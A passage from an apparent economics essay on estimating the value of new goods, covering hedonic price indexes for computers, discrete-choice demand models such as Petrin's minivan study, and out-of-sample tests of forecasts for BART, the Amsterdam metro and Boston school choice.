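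Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2004) are more optimistic. In *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models*, they show that data from a single market are generally enough to recover both tastes and technology in an additive model, where the influences on what a buyer will pay for a little more of a characteristic add together. They argue that earlier researchers thought this impossible because those researchers approximated the model with straight lines, which lost the information in its curves. The proof also needs an assumption about unrecorded tastes, which in the working-paper version must be statistically independent of the recorded variables, or at least have an average that doesn't vary with them.

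Without the additive structure, an economist can learn less from one market. Heckman, Matzkin and Nesheim (2010), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Nonadditive Hedonic Models*, work out what one market can still reveal under weak assumptions, and how data from several markets help. If people like the first buyer live in another town where fast machines are cheaper, they will choose a different machine there, and the economist will see a second point on the same demand curve. Rosen describes a similar opportunity when technology changes costs from one year to the next. Either way, the economist has to assume that tastes are the same in both towns or both years.

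### Why the price function moves

Somebody who only wants to predict the price of a new machine might not care about any of this. But the launch of new machines can also change the price function. Pakes explains why with a standard model in which each firm sells one product and sets its own price. The price of product i is then

pᵢ = mcᵢ + Dᵢ / |∂Dᵢ/∂pᵢ|

where mcᵢ is the cost of making one more unit and Dᵢ is the number sold. The last term is the markup, which is smaller when a price rise would drive away more customers. The hedonic price function is the average of cost plus markup among products with given characteristics.

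The markup depends on what else is on sale. While one firm has the fastest computer, it can charge a lot to buyers who want speed, because they can't get a machine as fast from anyone else. When a rival launches a machine with a faster chip, the old leader has to cut its price, even though neither its machine nor buyers' taste for speed has changed.

Pakes estimated price functions for personal computers in each year from 1995 to 1999, with between 154 and 264 observations a year. In his basic version, the coefficient on speed was 2.8 in 1995, −3.2 in 1996, −4.7 in 1997 and 16.8 in 1998, while the coefficient on speed squared always had the opposite sign. His tests rejected constant coefficients, and the largest break came in 1998, when Intel's Pentium II chip took over the market. He had expected this sort of instability and didn't regard it as a fault in the regression, though it would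 be a serious fault if the coefficients were meant to measure how much consumers value each characteristic.

Triplett had argued that sellers' market power doesn't weaken the link between prices and tastes, since a buyer who can't influence the price still buys up to the point where a little more is worth what it costs. Pakes holds that regression coefficients have no obvious interpretation in terms of tastes or costs. They disagree less than this suggests, because Pakes also uses Triplett's condition when a product has close substitutes. That condition applies to one buyer at the machine she chose, whereas a regression coefficient summarises a whole market, with gaps between products and many characteristics that improve together.

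Expensive computers in Pakes's data tended to have more speed, memory and disk space together, which made the regression's predictions for whole machines more reliable than its individual coefficients. If the coefficient on speed was too high, the one on memory was too low, and the errors largely cancelled. His price indexes barely changed when he added or removed characteristics. But when he used the separate coefficients to adjust one machine's price for its differences from another, as the Bureau then did, some of the indexes moved by a thousand per cent or more. The Bureau had avoided such results by using a simpler equation and setting coefficients with the wrong sign to zero. For a new computer that combined a fast chip with very little memory, the errors would no longer cancel, and the prediction could be badly wrong.

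### Four years of computer prices

Pakes mainly wanted to compare hedonic indexes with the traditional matched-model index, which averages the price changes of only those items on sale in both periods. Only about 15 per cent of the computers in his data were still on sale a year later. Newer machines had made many of the others obsolete, so the matched-model index left out the computers that had lost the most value. A hedonic index includes them by predicting what they would have sold for.

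| Annual change, per cent | 1995–96 | 1996–97 | 1997–98 | 1998–99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic index | −9.7 | −10.8 | −29.5 | −15.5 | −16.4 |
| Matched models, weighted by first-year sales | −1.3 | −0.2 | −8.0 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Matched models, weighted by sales in both years | +1.2 | +0.2 | +9.0 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| New year's machines, compared with prices predicted from the old year's function | −10.4 | −16.7 | −33.7 | −11.9 | −18.1 |

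The two matched-model rows even show changes in opposite directions. In 1997–98 only 8 per cent of the machines stayed on sale, and many of these were early Pentium II models whose prices and sales had both risen.

Matched-model indexes don't always miss falling prices. *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport) found that the average price of a computer fell by about 11 per cent a year from 1989 to 1992, and that a matched-model index fell much faster. Hedonic indexes also have errors when researchers fail to measure something that buyers notice. *Hedonic Price Indexes with Unobserved Product Characteristics, and Application to PC's* (Benkard and Bajari, 2003) develops a correction for this and estimates that the standard index for desktop computers was too high by about 1.4 per cent a year, which is small compared with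 the gap in Pakes's table.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to goods not yet on sale. Pakes used each year's price function to predict the prices of the following year's machines, then compared the predictions with the actual prices. The 1998 machines sold for a third less than the 1997 function predicted, so a manufacturer who had relied on that function would have set its prices about 50 per cent too high. Adjusting for the usual yearly fall in prices would not have been enough, because the fall in 1998 was two to three times as large as in the two previous years.

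Pakes also shows that a hedonic index can give a lower bound on buyers' gain from a change in the market without any knowledge of their tastes. Suppose a computer cost £1,000 last year and its price under the new price function is £840. Somebody who bought one last year could lose £160 of income and still afford the same computer and everything else she bought. The change is therefore worth at least £160 to her, and more if she prefers one of the new machines, provided that her old computer, or something at least as good, is still available.

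A new good may be worth much more than its price. Some people would have paid far more for a laptop than the shops charged, because they badly wanted a computer they could carry. The price index doesn't include their gain or the benefit of having more models to choose from. To measure either, an economist needs a model of demand, such as the curve that Hausman fitted to cereal sales.

### What statistical agencies do

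Governments use price indexes to adjust pensions and tax thresholds, so errors in valuing new goods can be expensive. The Boskin Commission, appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee, estimated in *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) that the consumer price index was overstating the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed about 0.6 points to new products and quality improvements. The commission warned that the full 1.1-point error, if it continued, would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

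The Bureau then changed several of its methods, but most of the problem with new goods remained. According to GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a report from Congress's audit office, former members of the commission later put the remaining error at 0.73 to 0.9 points, mostly from new products and quality change. Robert Gordon, a former commission member, estimated 0.65 points in 2000, after counting improvements the Bureau had announced but not yet made.

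The Bureau has to deal with changing products all the time. In 1995 its staff had to find substitutes for about 30 per cent of the items they were supposed to follow through the year, according to the National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002). A list that the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated in August 2025 gives the method for each of more than 200 categories:

- Hedonic adjustments apply to 35 categories. They include most clothing and footwear, watches, phones, televisions, photographic equipment, refrigerators, washing machines, cookers, microwave ovens, and internet and cable services. Wireless phone service has a hedonic method of its own.
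- Personal computers and new, used and leased vehicles have cost-based adjustments. For these, the Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies the wholesale cost of a new component by a markup.
- Most of the remaining categories have no adjustment, including breakfast cereal, milk, software and prescription drugs. Rents have separate adjustments, mainly for the age of the building.

The cost-based group includes cars, which Court studied, and computers, which Pakes studied. A component's cost is easier to find than its hedonic price, but it is an even worse measure of what the component is worth to a buyer. Where the Bureau does use hedonic equations, it re-estimates them about every two years, but the equation for computers changed greatly within one year.

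The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no quality adjustment for some improvements. If a new smartphone differs from the old one only in how fast it charges wirelessly, the Bureau compares the two prices directly because it considers that such a change provides little value to the consumer. Its staff make this judgement about what buyers want rather than deriving it from the regression.

### A characteristic that no product has

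Suppose that in 1995 an economist wanted to predict the price of a computer with a DVD drive, a feature that Pakes included in his regressions. A simple price function might be

price = a + b × speed + d × DVD

where DVD is 1 for a machine with a drive and 0 for a machine without. In 1995 it was 0 for every computer in the world. Whatever number the economist chose for d, the last term would be zero, and the equation would fit the prices equally well with d at £10 or £10,000. The tea drinker's purchases before coffee arrived were consistent with several utility functions for the same reason.

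More data of the same kind wouldn't help, even from a million computers, and neither would a longer list of characteristics, such as those researchers now extract from product descriptions and photographs. The economist could ask what a DVD drive costs to make, but that only suggests what a seller might charge. Or she could describe the drive as a way to store more data and use the price of storage on existing machines. Pakes did something similar when he valued new computers with the previous year's price function. Some of the new chip types had not existed in the earlier year, so he left chip type out of the equation and relied on speed, memory and other characteristics that both years shared. His calculation put no price on anything else that buyers liked about a new chip.

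An economist who waits for the first sales can estimate d, but the estimate may not last. Several new features appeared during the years Pakes studied, and their coefficients started large and shrank as manufacturers made the features standard.

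## How much of a new good's estimated value comes from its characteristics?

Many economists use a discrete-choice model to measure what a new good is worth to people who would have paid more than its price. In this model, each buyer picks one product from a list or buys none. Daniel McFadden developed the standard version in the 1970s and used it to forecast ridership on a new railway in the San Francisco Bay Area.

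The model keeps Lancaster's characteristics and taste weights, but adds two terms for what the measured characteristics don't explain. When economists use the model to value a new good, these two terms sometimes contribute far more to the estimate than the characteristics do.

### What the model adds to Lancaster

Buyer i's utility from product j is

uᵢⱼ = Σₖ βᵢₖxⱼₖ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here xⱼₖ is the amount of characteristic k in the product and βᵢₖ is the buyer's taste weight for it, so the sum is Lancaster's part of the model. The price is pⱼ, and the price coefficient α is the utility she loses for each extra pound she spends, so dividing utility by α converts it into money.

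The term ξⱼ (xi) is the product's unobserved characteristic, which buyers respond to but the researcher has not measured. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) gives brand reputation and promotional activity as examples. Economists infer ξⱼ from sales. If a car sells better than its size, power and price would suggest, they raise its ξⱼ until the model's predicted sales match actual sales.

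The last term, εᵢⱼ, is the taste for products. It is a separate random number for each buyer and product, unrelated to the product's characteristics. For example, one buyer happens to like the Ford Escort and another doesn't. Without this term, the model can predict that nobody will buy a product that people do buy, and the calculations are harder.

The meaning of the random number, ε, is less clear. *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand* (Bajari and Benkard, 2003) repeats four possibilities from earlier work by the economist Charles Manski: characteristics missing from the data, unrecorded differences between buyers, measurement errors, and an equation of the wrong form. The usual calculation counts all of ε as a benefit to the buyer. She does benefit from a car whose unrecorded shape suits her, but not from a researcher's measurement error.

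In the simplest version, the plain logit, everybody has the same taste weights, and ε follows a distribution that leads to convenient formulas. Write vⱼ for a product's utility without ε. Then

share of people who choose j = exp(vⱼ) / Σ exp(v)

average benefit per person = ln(Σ exp(v)) / α

Both sums run over all options, including buying nothing if that is possible. The second formula leaves out a constant that cancels when we compare two situations.

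### A bus in a second colour

Nevo (2012), in *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, traces the best-known problem with these formulas to Debreu in 1960. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. The commuters are colour-blind, so the two buses are the same to them. Half will still drive, and the rest will split between the two buses.

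We set v to zero for the car and the red bus, which gives each a share of one half. The blue bus is identical to the red one, so its v should be zero too. We also assume that α is 0.5 per pound.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Average benefit per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | ln 2 / α = £1.39 |
| Logit forecast | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | ln 3 / α = £2.20 |
| What happens | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | £1.39 |

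The logit predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to a bus, and that the average commuter will gain ln(1.5)/α, or 81p a trip. The gain comes entirely from ε, because every commuter gets a new random number for the blue bus, and for a third of them it is the highest of the three. Adding buses in more colours would raise the measured benefit without limit. With ten buses identical except for colour, the benefit would be £3.41 a trip higher than with one.

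An economist can correct the mistake once the blue bus is running and she can observe the actual shares. To match them, she has to lower ξ for both buses to ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The sum in the formula is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the average benefit returns to ln 2/α. This is the right answer, but the lower ξ implies that the red bus has become worse, which it hasn't.

The correction works only if she has data from before and after the change. If she has only the later shares and uses the model to predict what would happen without the blue bus, she will keep the red bus's ξ at −0.69. The sum then falls to 1.5, and she will estimate that the blue bus provides a benefit of ln(4/3)/α, or 58p a trip, when it actually provides none.

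### The minivan

Economists often have to do this kind of calculation when they value a real new good. In 1984 Chrysler launched the Dodge Caravan, a minivan with much of the room of a van and the front-wheel drive of a car, and sold 170,000 in the first year. In *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, Petrin (2002) estimated how much extra money its buyers would have needed to be equally well off if minivans had not existed and other vehicles' prices had changed accordingly.

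He used US sales of new vehicles from 1981 to 1993 to compare four versions of the model. The figures below are in 1982–84 dollars, in which the average minivan cost $8,722.

| | Plain logit | Plain logit with price corrected | Varied taste weights | Varied taste weights and data on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per minivan buyer | $13,652 | $7,414 | $3,171 | $1,247 |
| Part due to characteristics | −$81,469 | −$44,249 | −$820 | $851 |
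| Part due to taste for products | $95,121 | $51,663 | $3,991 | $396 |
| Predicted average income of minivan buyers | $23,728 | $23,728 | $99,018 | $36,091 |

The difference between the first two columns comes from the price coefficient. Cars with good unmeasured qualities tend to cost more, so a simple regression underestimates how much high prices deter buyers. Petrin corrected for this partly by using the characteristics of competing vehicles, since close rivals push a car's price down for reasons unrelated to its own unmeasured qualities. The correction almost doubled the price coefficient and so almost halved the estimated gain.

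Manuel Trajtenberg had run into an extreme form of this problem in 1989, when he used a similar model to value the CT scanner. According to Nevo, Trajtenberg did not correct for hidden quality, and his estimates implied that buyers preferred to pay more. The model converts benefits into money by dividing by the price coefficient, which gives meaningless values if the coefficient has the wrong sign, so Trajtenberg first had to make a further adjustment based on hedonic prices.

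Even after Petrin's correction, the plain logit implies that the average buyer would have paid about $16,000 for a minivan, at a time when many other roomy vehicles cost far less. The formula for average benefit shows why. If a product has a share s of the market, removing it lowers the average benefit by −ln(1 − s)/α. Only the people who chose it lose anything, so the loss per buyer is

−ln(1 − s) / (sα)

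When s is small, this is almost exactly 1/α. Petrin's two price coefficients, about 0.07 and 0.13 per thousand dollars, give roughly $14,300 and $7,700, close to his figures of $13,652 and $7,414. The plain logit would have given about the same value per buyer for any vehicle with a small market share, including an exact copy of one already on sale, so its estimate contains almost no information about minivans.

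The split between characteristics and taste for products is even stranger. In the second column, minivan buyers value the characteristics of their next-best option $44,249 more than the minivan's, but they also have a random taste (ε) for the minivan worth $51,663. Most households buy no new vehicle in a given year, so a plain logit has to treat buying nothing as very attractive. It can then explain the few who buy a minivan only by giving them a very large ε in its favour.

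For the third column, Petrin let taste weights differ between buyers, as Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) had done in a study of the American car market. A buyer who loves space will then tend to replace a minivan with another roomy vehicle, so she loses less if the minivan is unavailable. Petrin shows how sales figures can reveal such differences with an example of three cars, two of them roomy, that each have a third of the market. If one roomy car disappears and the other's share rises to two-thirds, its new buyers must care about room. If the two remaining cars instead share the market equally, there is no evidence that people differ in how much they care about it.

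In practice, total sales provided little information about these differences. None of the eight estimates that concerned family vehicles was larger than its own margin of error, and the model overestimated the average minivan buyer's income by almost $60,000. Petrin therefore required the model to reproduce averages for buyers from a government survey of household spending. Minivan buyers' households, for example, averaged 3.86 people, compared with 2.58 for all households. Although the survey included only 120 minivan purchases, the estimates became much more precise and the average gain fell to $1,247.

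Characteristics account for about two-thirds of that figure. But nobody could have calculated the $851 in 1983 from the minivan's size, power and fuel economy. It includes the minivan's ξ, which Petrin inferred from its sales. His list of characteristics also includes "minivan" itself, which is 1 for minivans and 0 for everything else. Before 1984 it was 0 for every vehicle on the market, so economists could not have estimated its value, just as they could not have estimated the value of a DVD drive in 1995.

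Petrin estimates that people who didn't buy a minivan received $157 million of the $367 million total gain to consumers in 1984, because most rival firms cut their prices. In his simulation, General Motors' Chevrolet Celebrity station wagon became $127 cheaper, while Chrysler's own LeBaron wagon became $297 more expensive. Chrysler lost less from raising the LeBaron's price because some of the customers who left would buy its minivan instead.

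### What buyers would have chosen instead

A new good is worth most to people who have no close substitute for it, so the most useful thing to know about a buyer is what she would otherwise have bought. *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 2003) uses direct evidence of this from a survey in which General Motors asked people who bought new vehicles in the 1993 model year which vehicle they would have chosen if their own had not been available. The sample covered 37,500 buyers and 203 models.

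People's second choices usually resembled their first choices. The correlation was about 0.7 for price and for whether the vehicle was a minivan, and about 0.6 for size. A logit could not reproduce this pattern, even when Berry and colleagues let taste weights depend on each household's income, size, age and location. For every car in a selection of popular vehicles, it predicted that the most common second choice would be a full-size Ford pickup truck, because so many people bought one.

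Their full model also let taste weights differ for unrecorded reasons. For 17 popular vehicles, the model's predicted second choice was the most common actual one nine times and among the top three 15 times. Berry and colleagues had used the same survey answers to estimate the model, so this was not an independent test, although they had matched only overall patterns in the characteristics rather than particular pairs of vehicles. No set of household details they tried could replace the unrecorded differences, so a carmaker who knew every household's income and family size would still have struggled to predict who would switch to a new model.

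Second choices show which vehicle a buyer would have bought instead, but not how much money would have persuaded her to switch, so Berry and colleagues had to get that from other sources. A model of how carmakers set prices gave a value of −3.58 for one of the main price parameters. General Motors' staff believed that a 1 per cent rise in all new-vehicle prices would cut total sales by about 1 per cent, and matching that belief required a value of −11. Using one value rather than the other made almost no difference to the predicted second choices, but it greatly changed buyers' estimated sensitivity to price, and any estimate of a new vehicle model's value in dollars depends on that sensitivity.

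### Limiting the taste for products

Varied taste weights make ε less important, but each new product still gets its own set of random numbers. Bajari and Benkard prove that in models of this kind, some people will buy a given product at any price, however good and cheap its rivals are. They also prove that as the number of products grows, the share of a buyer's utility that comes from measured characteristics tends towards zero, and the money needed to compensate her for losing the whole market grows without limit. These results also hold with varied taste weights, provided ε has no upper bound.

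Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, object that the standard model does not allow a market to become crowded. Its random terms keep any two products equally far apart, however many there are. The paper contrasts this with shops spaced evenly along a street. Two shops, one at each end, are a full street apart. With three shops, two chosen at random are two-thirds of a street apart on average, and with five they are half a street apart.

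They suggest two ways to change this. One is to lower each product's utility as the number of products rises, because shops have limited space and new products push old ones off the shelves. The other is to make ε less variable in larger markets, because later products may differ from earlier ones only in ways that matter less. Estimating the size of either adjustment requires data from markets with different numbers of products.

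In one of Bajari and Benkard's simulations, increasing the number of products from two to ten raised buyers' benefit by 24 per cent, but a standard model estimated 54 per cent. They then studied 428 Yellow Pages telephone directories. Under the standard logit, the seventh and eighth directories in an area still brought more than a third of the benefit of the first, which is hard to believe because the directories list mostly the same businesses. Bajari and Benkard estimated that the best number of directories was more than ten under the logit but five with a more flexible random term.

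Researchers can use this correction to estimate how quickly people tire of additional directories, but not to predict whether the next product will be another directory or something quite different. The correction also depends on the form of crowding they assume. When Ackerberg and Rysman simulated a market in which products differed by their location along a line, their adjusted model estimated buyers' sensitivity to price well but still gave unrealistic figures for buyers' benefit.

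Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, remove the taste for products but keep the characteristics, the varied taste weights and ξ. Two products with the same characteristics, including ξ, are then perfect substitutes. The blue bus adds no value, and it would have no passengers if it charged a penny more than the red bus. The benefit of a new product is limited by how far its characteristics are from those of existing products. As the gaps between products fill up, the gain from another one shrinks towards zero.

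This is much closer to Lancaster's original model, in which the contents of existing cereals limited what anybody would pay for a new one, and it has some of the same weaknesses. A model without ε predicts that a product will sell nothing if a cheaper rival is better in every respect, but Wierenga's shoppers bought plenty of cucumber despite such a rival. Bajari and Benkard found that a similar model they developed could greatly overstate buyers' willingness to switch when there were many products. They suspect this is because it assumes that buyers know about all of them. Models without ε are also slower to estimate. In one small example, Berry and Pakes's most exact method took about 50 times as long as the standard one.

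Removing ε does not always change the estimated benefit much. Nevo reports that when Berry and Pakes tried both models on simulated data, the models gave different predictions of how buyers would switch between products but similar estimates of buyers' gains. The ξ terms had adjusted to fit the observed sales, as they did for the two buses, and cancelled most of the spurious benefit. A forecaster cannot rely on this, because the new good has no sales to which ξ can be fitted.

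### Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios without characteristics

Hausman avoided both additional terms by estimating demand for brands of cereal directly, without using their characteristics. The main difficulty is the number of coefficients to estimate. Nevo points out that with 100 brands, the sales of each may depend on the prices of all 100, which would require at least 10,000 coefficients. Hausman reduced the number by splitting the decision into three levels: how much cereal to buy, how much of each broad type, and which brand within a type.

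Hausman used supermarket scanner data from seven cities over 137 weeks. According to Nevo's summary, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios were worth about $78.1 million a year to American shoppers if the new brand left other prices unchanged, and about $66.8 million after allowing for its effect on those prices. Hausman concluded that neglecting new brands could bias the price index by 20 to 25 per cent. Nevo says most economists find these figures too high, though he questions whether they are.

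The economist Timothy Bresnahan, who with Robert Gordon edited the volume containing the study, objected to how Hausman had estimated shoppers' sensitivity to price. A shop may charge more for a cereal because its costs have risen or because demand has, and only the first kind of price rise shows how shoppers respond to price. Hausman tried to isolate these cost-driven changes by using the same cereal's prices in other cities, on the assumption that cities share factory costs but not local changes in demand. Bresnahan replied that a national advertising campaign can raise demand in every city at once, which would make shoppers seem less sensitive to price than they are and the brand seem more valuable. Hausman defended his method, and the two exchanged further replies, but the data contained nothing on advertising that could have settled the matter.

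For a product already on sale, Hausman's approach has the advantage of not assuming that each brand has randomly distributed buyers who would pay any price for it. With a suitable demand curve, the estimated value therefore stays finite without correction. Bajari and Benkard note that he favoured linear and quadratic curves for this reason. The estimate still depends on the shape of the curve, and Berry and Pakes mention that some of his other specifications gave an infinite gain. A model based on characteristics uses slightly more evidence, because it can also draw on the prices of similar products.

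Hausman's method still needs sales data for the new brand. Before the launch, an economist could at most decide which type of cereal it belongs to, and that decision relies on the brand's characteristics.

### A car that nobody has built

A discrete-choice model can forecast demand for an unreleased product if the economist supplies its price and characteristics. But the model gives no value for the new product's ξ, because economists estimate ξ by fitting the model to sales, and the new product has none.

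The gap matters because predicted sales are very sensitive to ξ. In a plain logit, raising the ξ of a product with a small market share by 0.7 roughly doubles its sales. Nevo describes three ways to proceed when there are no data from the situation of interest: build a model of how ξ arises, assume a value, or calculate results for a range of values. The last is the most cautious, but the forecasts will vary widely if the range is wide.

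Berry and colleagues assumed a value for ξ when they simulated the launch of two luxury sport utility vehicles in the 1993 market, one from Toyota and one from Mercedes. They gave both the measured characteristics of the best-selling sport utility vehicle, the Ford Explorer. They based the Toyota's ξ on the average for all Toyota cars and the Mercedes's ξ on the cheaper end of the Mercedes range. They used a hedonic regression to set the prices, which came to $30,240 for the Toyota and about $3,500 more for the Mercedes. They kept the prices of all other vehicles fixed.

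In the simulation, the Mercedes attracted about a third as many buyers as the Explorer, mostly from other sport utility vehicles and a few from luxury cars. The Toyota sold less well, and would have needed a further price cut of about $1,000 to match the Mercedes. The two vehicles had identical measured characteristics and the Toyota was already cheaper, so everyone should have preferred the Toyota if only those characteristics and price mattered. The Mercedes sold better only because Berry and colleagues had assumed that its maker's reputation for cars would carry over to sport utility vehicles, which it had never sold in America.

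That assumption may well have been reasonable. Mercedes launched its M-Class later in the 1990s, and observers generally considered it a success. But other new models had appeared by then and the economy had changed, so Berry and colleagues could not use its sales to test their forecast precisely.

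## How accurate were forecasts made before a new good arrived?

To test a forecast fairly, an economist has to fit the model before the new good arrives and then record what people do once they can buy it. McFadden saw a chance to do this in the early 1970s, while Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco Bay Area's new railway, was under construction. He set out to forecast how many people would use it to get to work.

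His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, gives these results:

| Journey to work | Predicted share, per cent | Actual share, per cent | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | +2.7 |
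| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | +0.1 |

Planners officially forecast that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. They based this loosely on a gravity model, in which travel between two districts rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden says they also added some "BART boosterism". Melvin Webber, who worked on a study of BART's effects, notes in *ACCESS Magazine* that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

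An earlier paper from McFadden's own project shows that the original model's error was much larger than 0.1 percentage points. An error that small would be remarkable for a railway that nobody had yet used.

### A train treated as a bus

Train (1977) describes the forecast in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*. He fitted a logit model to the choices of 771 workers before BART opened, when they could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The measured characteristics included cost, time in the vehicle, walking time and waiting time. The estimates implied that a commuter would give up about 2.4 minutes' wages to avoid a minute of walking.

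Train could calculate BART's fares and journey times. But his model also gave each option a constant for everything he had not measured, such as comfort and the risk of crime, and he had no data from which to estimate BART's. He therefore borrowed the constants from the bus, so the model treated BART as a bus with different fares and journey times. He split BART into three options, according to how people reached the station. Walking to BART and taking a bus to it both got the constant for walking to a bus, while driving to BART got the constant for driving to a bus.

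This is how the forecast compared with what workers did after BART opened:

| Journey to work | Predicted share, per cent | Actual share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| BART, total | 12.3 | 6.8 |

The model predicted almost twice as many BART riders as there were, and its forecast was closer to the official forecast of 15 per cent than to the actual share.

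Most of the error came from people the model predicted would walk to the station. Train removed that option from the model, dropped the four people in the sample who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. When the separate bus and BART rows are added together, his new figures match McFadden's published table to the decimal. The well-known 6.3 per cent therefore appears to be a prediction that leaves out one way of using BART, which the researchers dropped after they knew the model had predicted it badly. Webber remembers McFadden projecting half the official number of riders before the trains ran, so there may also have been an earlier forecast of about 6 per cent.

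Train's calculation made sense because, in a logit, removing an option leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged, so he could check whether the model worked for the remaining options. The model did fairly well, but this is a much easier test than forecasting how many people will use a new railway.

McFadden admits that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because his team overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. Train's full forecast has similar errors, but they don't cancel out. It was 6.9 percentage points too high for people who walked to the station and only 1.3 points too low for people who drove there.

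The sample was also too small to support a claim of near-perfect accuracy. If four people made up 0.63 per cent of it, there were about 635 workers, of whom about 43 used BART, so the margin of error on BART's actual share was about two percentage points either way. Even a perfect model would usually have missed the sample's figure by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Why the model expected people to walk to the station

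One possible explanation is the red bus and blue bus problem. The logit may have exaggerated how many drivers would switch to public transport when BART added three more ways to use it. Train tried two alternative models in which people first chose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then chose a form of public transport. The original model had overestimated public transport use by 37 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the first alternative and 22 per cent for the second. Train concluded that the logit's structure was not the main cause, although the second alternative removed about two-fifths of the error.

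Another possibility is that people valued the same characteristic differently on a train. A minute on BART might be less unpleasant than a minute on a bus because the trains were more comfortable. Train tested this for time on board, walking time, the interval between services and the wait when changing, and found no statistically significant differences. This is mildly encouraging for Lancaster's approach, which assumes that a characteristic has the same value whichever good supplies it. But the sample included so few BART riders that the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

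The evidence was clearer for the characteristics that the model left out. When Train fitted a new model to choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus, so something unmeasured was putting people off. A rough calculation that treats all commuters alike shows that about 37 extra minutes of walking a day would have been needed to reduce the predicted share from 7.5 to 0.6 per cent. Train mentions that car parks surrounded many stations and may have been unpleasant to walk through, but he did not identify the cause.

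The data also contained a mistake. The researchers estimated journey times for 1975 from a computer simulation of the transport system that planners expected by 1980. They removed the bus routes that did not yet exist but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, even though bus services had barely changed. The mistake probably explains why the model still predicted too many bus passengers after Train had removed walking to BART. In Lancaster's terms, the researchers had put the wrong numbers in the consumption technology, and better taste weights could not have corrected them.

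BART was a fairly familiar kind of new good. Commuters already knew about fares, waiting and time spent in a vehicle, and the model had estimated how much they cared about each. The forecast also had an advantage over official forecasts, because Train used the actual incomes and car ownership of workers surveyed after the opening and so did not have to predict how the population would change.

Other work from the period also casts doubt on the taste weights. In *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers in Modeling the Choice*, Talvitie and Kirshner (1978) compared models for Washington, Minneapolis–St Paul, and the Bay Area before and after BART. Their results were partly contradictory, but they concluded that the coefficients didn't appear to carry over within a region, between regions or over time.

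### A new line on an old metro

In July 2018, Amsterdam opened a north–south metro line. Its passengers already had buses, trams and other metro lines, so the new line was much more similar to the existing options than BART had been. It differed mainly in having more frequent trains and some deeper stations.

Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, fitted a model to about 382,000 morning journeys made before the opening and tested it on about 563,000 made afterwards. Most of the coefficients changed between the two periods. Even so, the first model predicted the later journeys about as well as a model fitted to them, and its predicted shares for bus, tram and metro were close to the actual ones. It was less accurate for individual routes and sections of line.

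The Amsterdam model predicted well even though its coefficients were unstable. Something similar happened with Pakes's computers, where the errors in separate coefficients largely cancelled when he added them up. Dixit and colleagues also drew up the Amsterdam model's list of routes from journeys that passengers had actually made, including those made after the opening. This made prediction easier, because a planner in 2017 would have had to guess which new routes people would consider.

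Their most interesting result for Lancaster's theory came from a simpler version of the model, which gave time on board and changes of vehicle the same value on every type of transport. Its predictions were much worse. These passengers valued ten minutes on a tram differently from ten minutes on a metro, although a table of characteristics might list both as "ten minutes of travel".

Such tests are unusual. Dixit and colleagues cite a review which found that only 4 per cent of academic transport papers published between 2014 and 2018 tested a model outside the setting used to fit it.

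### When only the menu changes

Part of a forecast's error may have nothing to do with the good being new. One way to measure that part is to check forecasts for cases where the options change but none of them is new.

In 2014, Boston changed the rules for choosing a public school. Families had previously chosen from schools in one of three large zones. The new plan gave each family its own list, based on where it lived and on the quality of nearby schools. Before the change, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi used families' earlier choices to forecast which schools people would pick, how far children would travel and how many would be left without a place. They published these forecasts before the new plan began, and assessed them in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017).

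For one of the two entry grades Pathak and Shi studied, a simple rule of thumb did as well as their discrete-choice models. The main problem was their forecast of who would apply. When they replaced it with the actual applicants, the discrete-choice models beat the simple rule. This is fairly good evidence for the method, since it shows that preferences estimated under one set of options can predict choices under another. But the schools were the same, so Pathak and Shi already had data on how attractive each one was to families, which reflected any qualities they could not measure directly.

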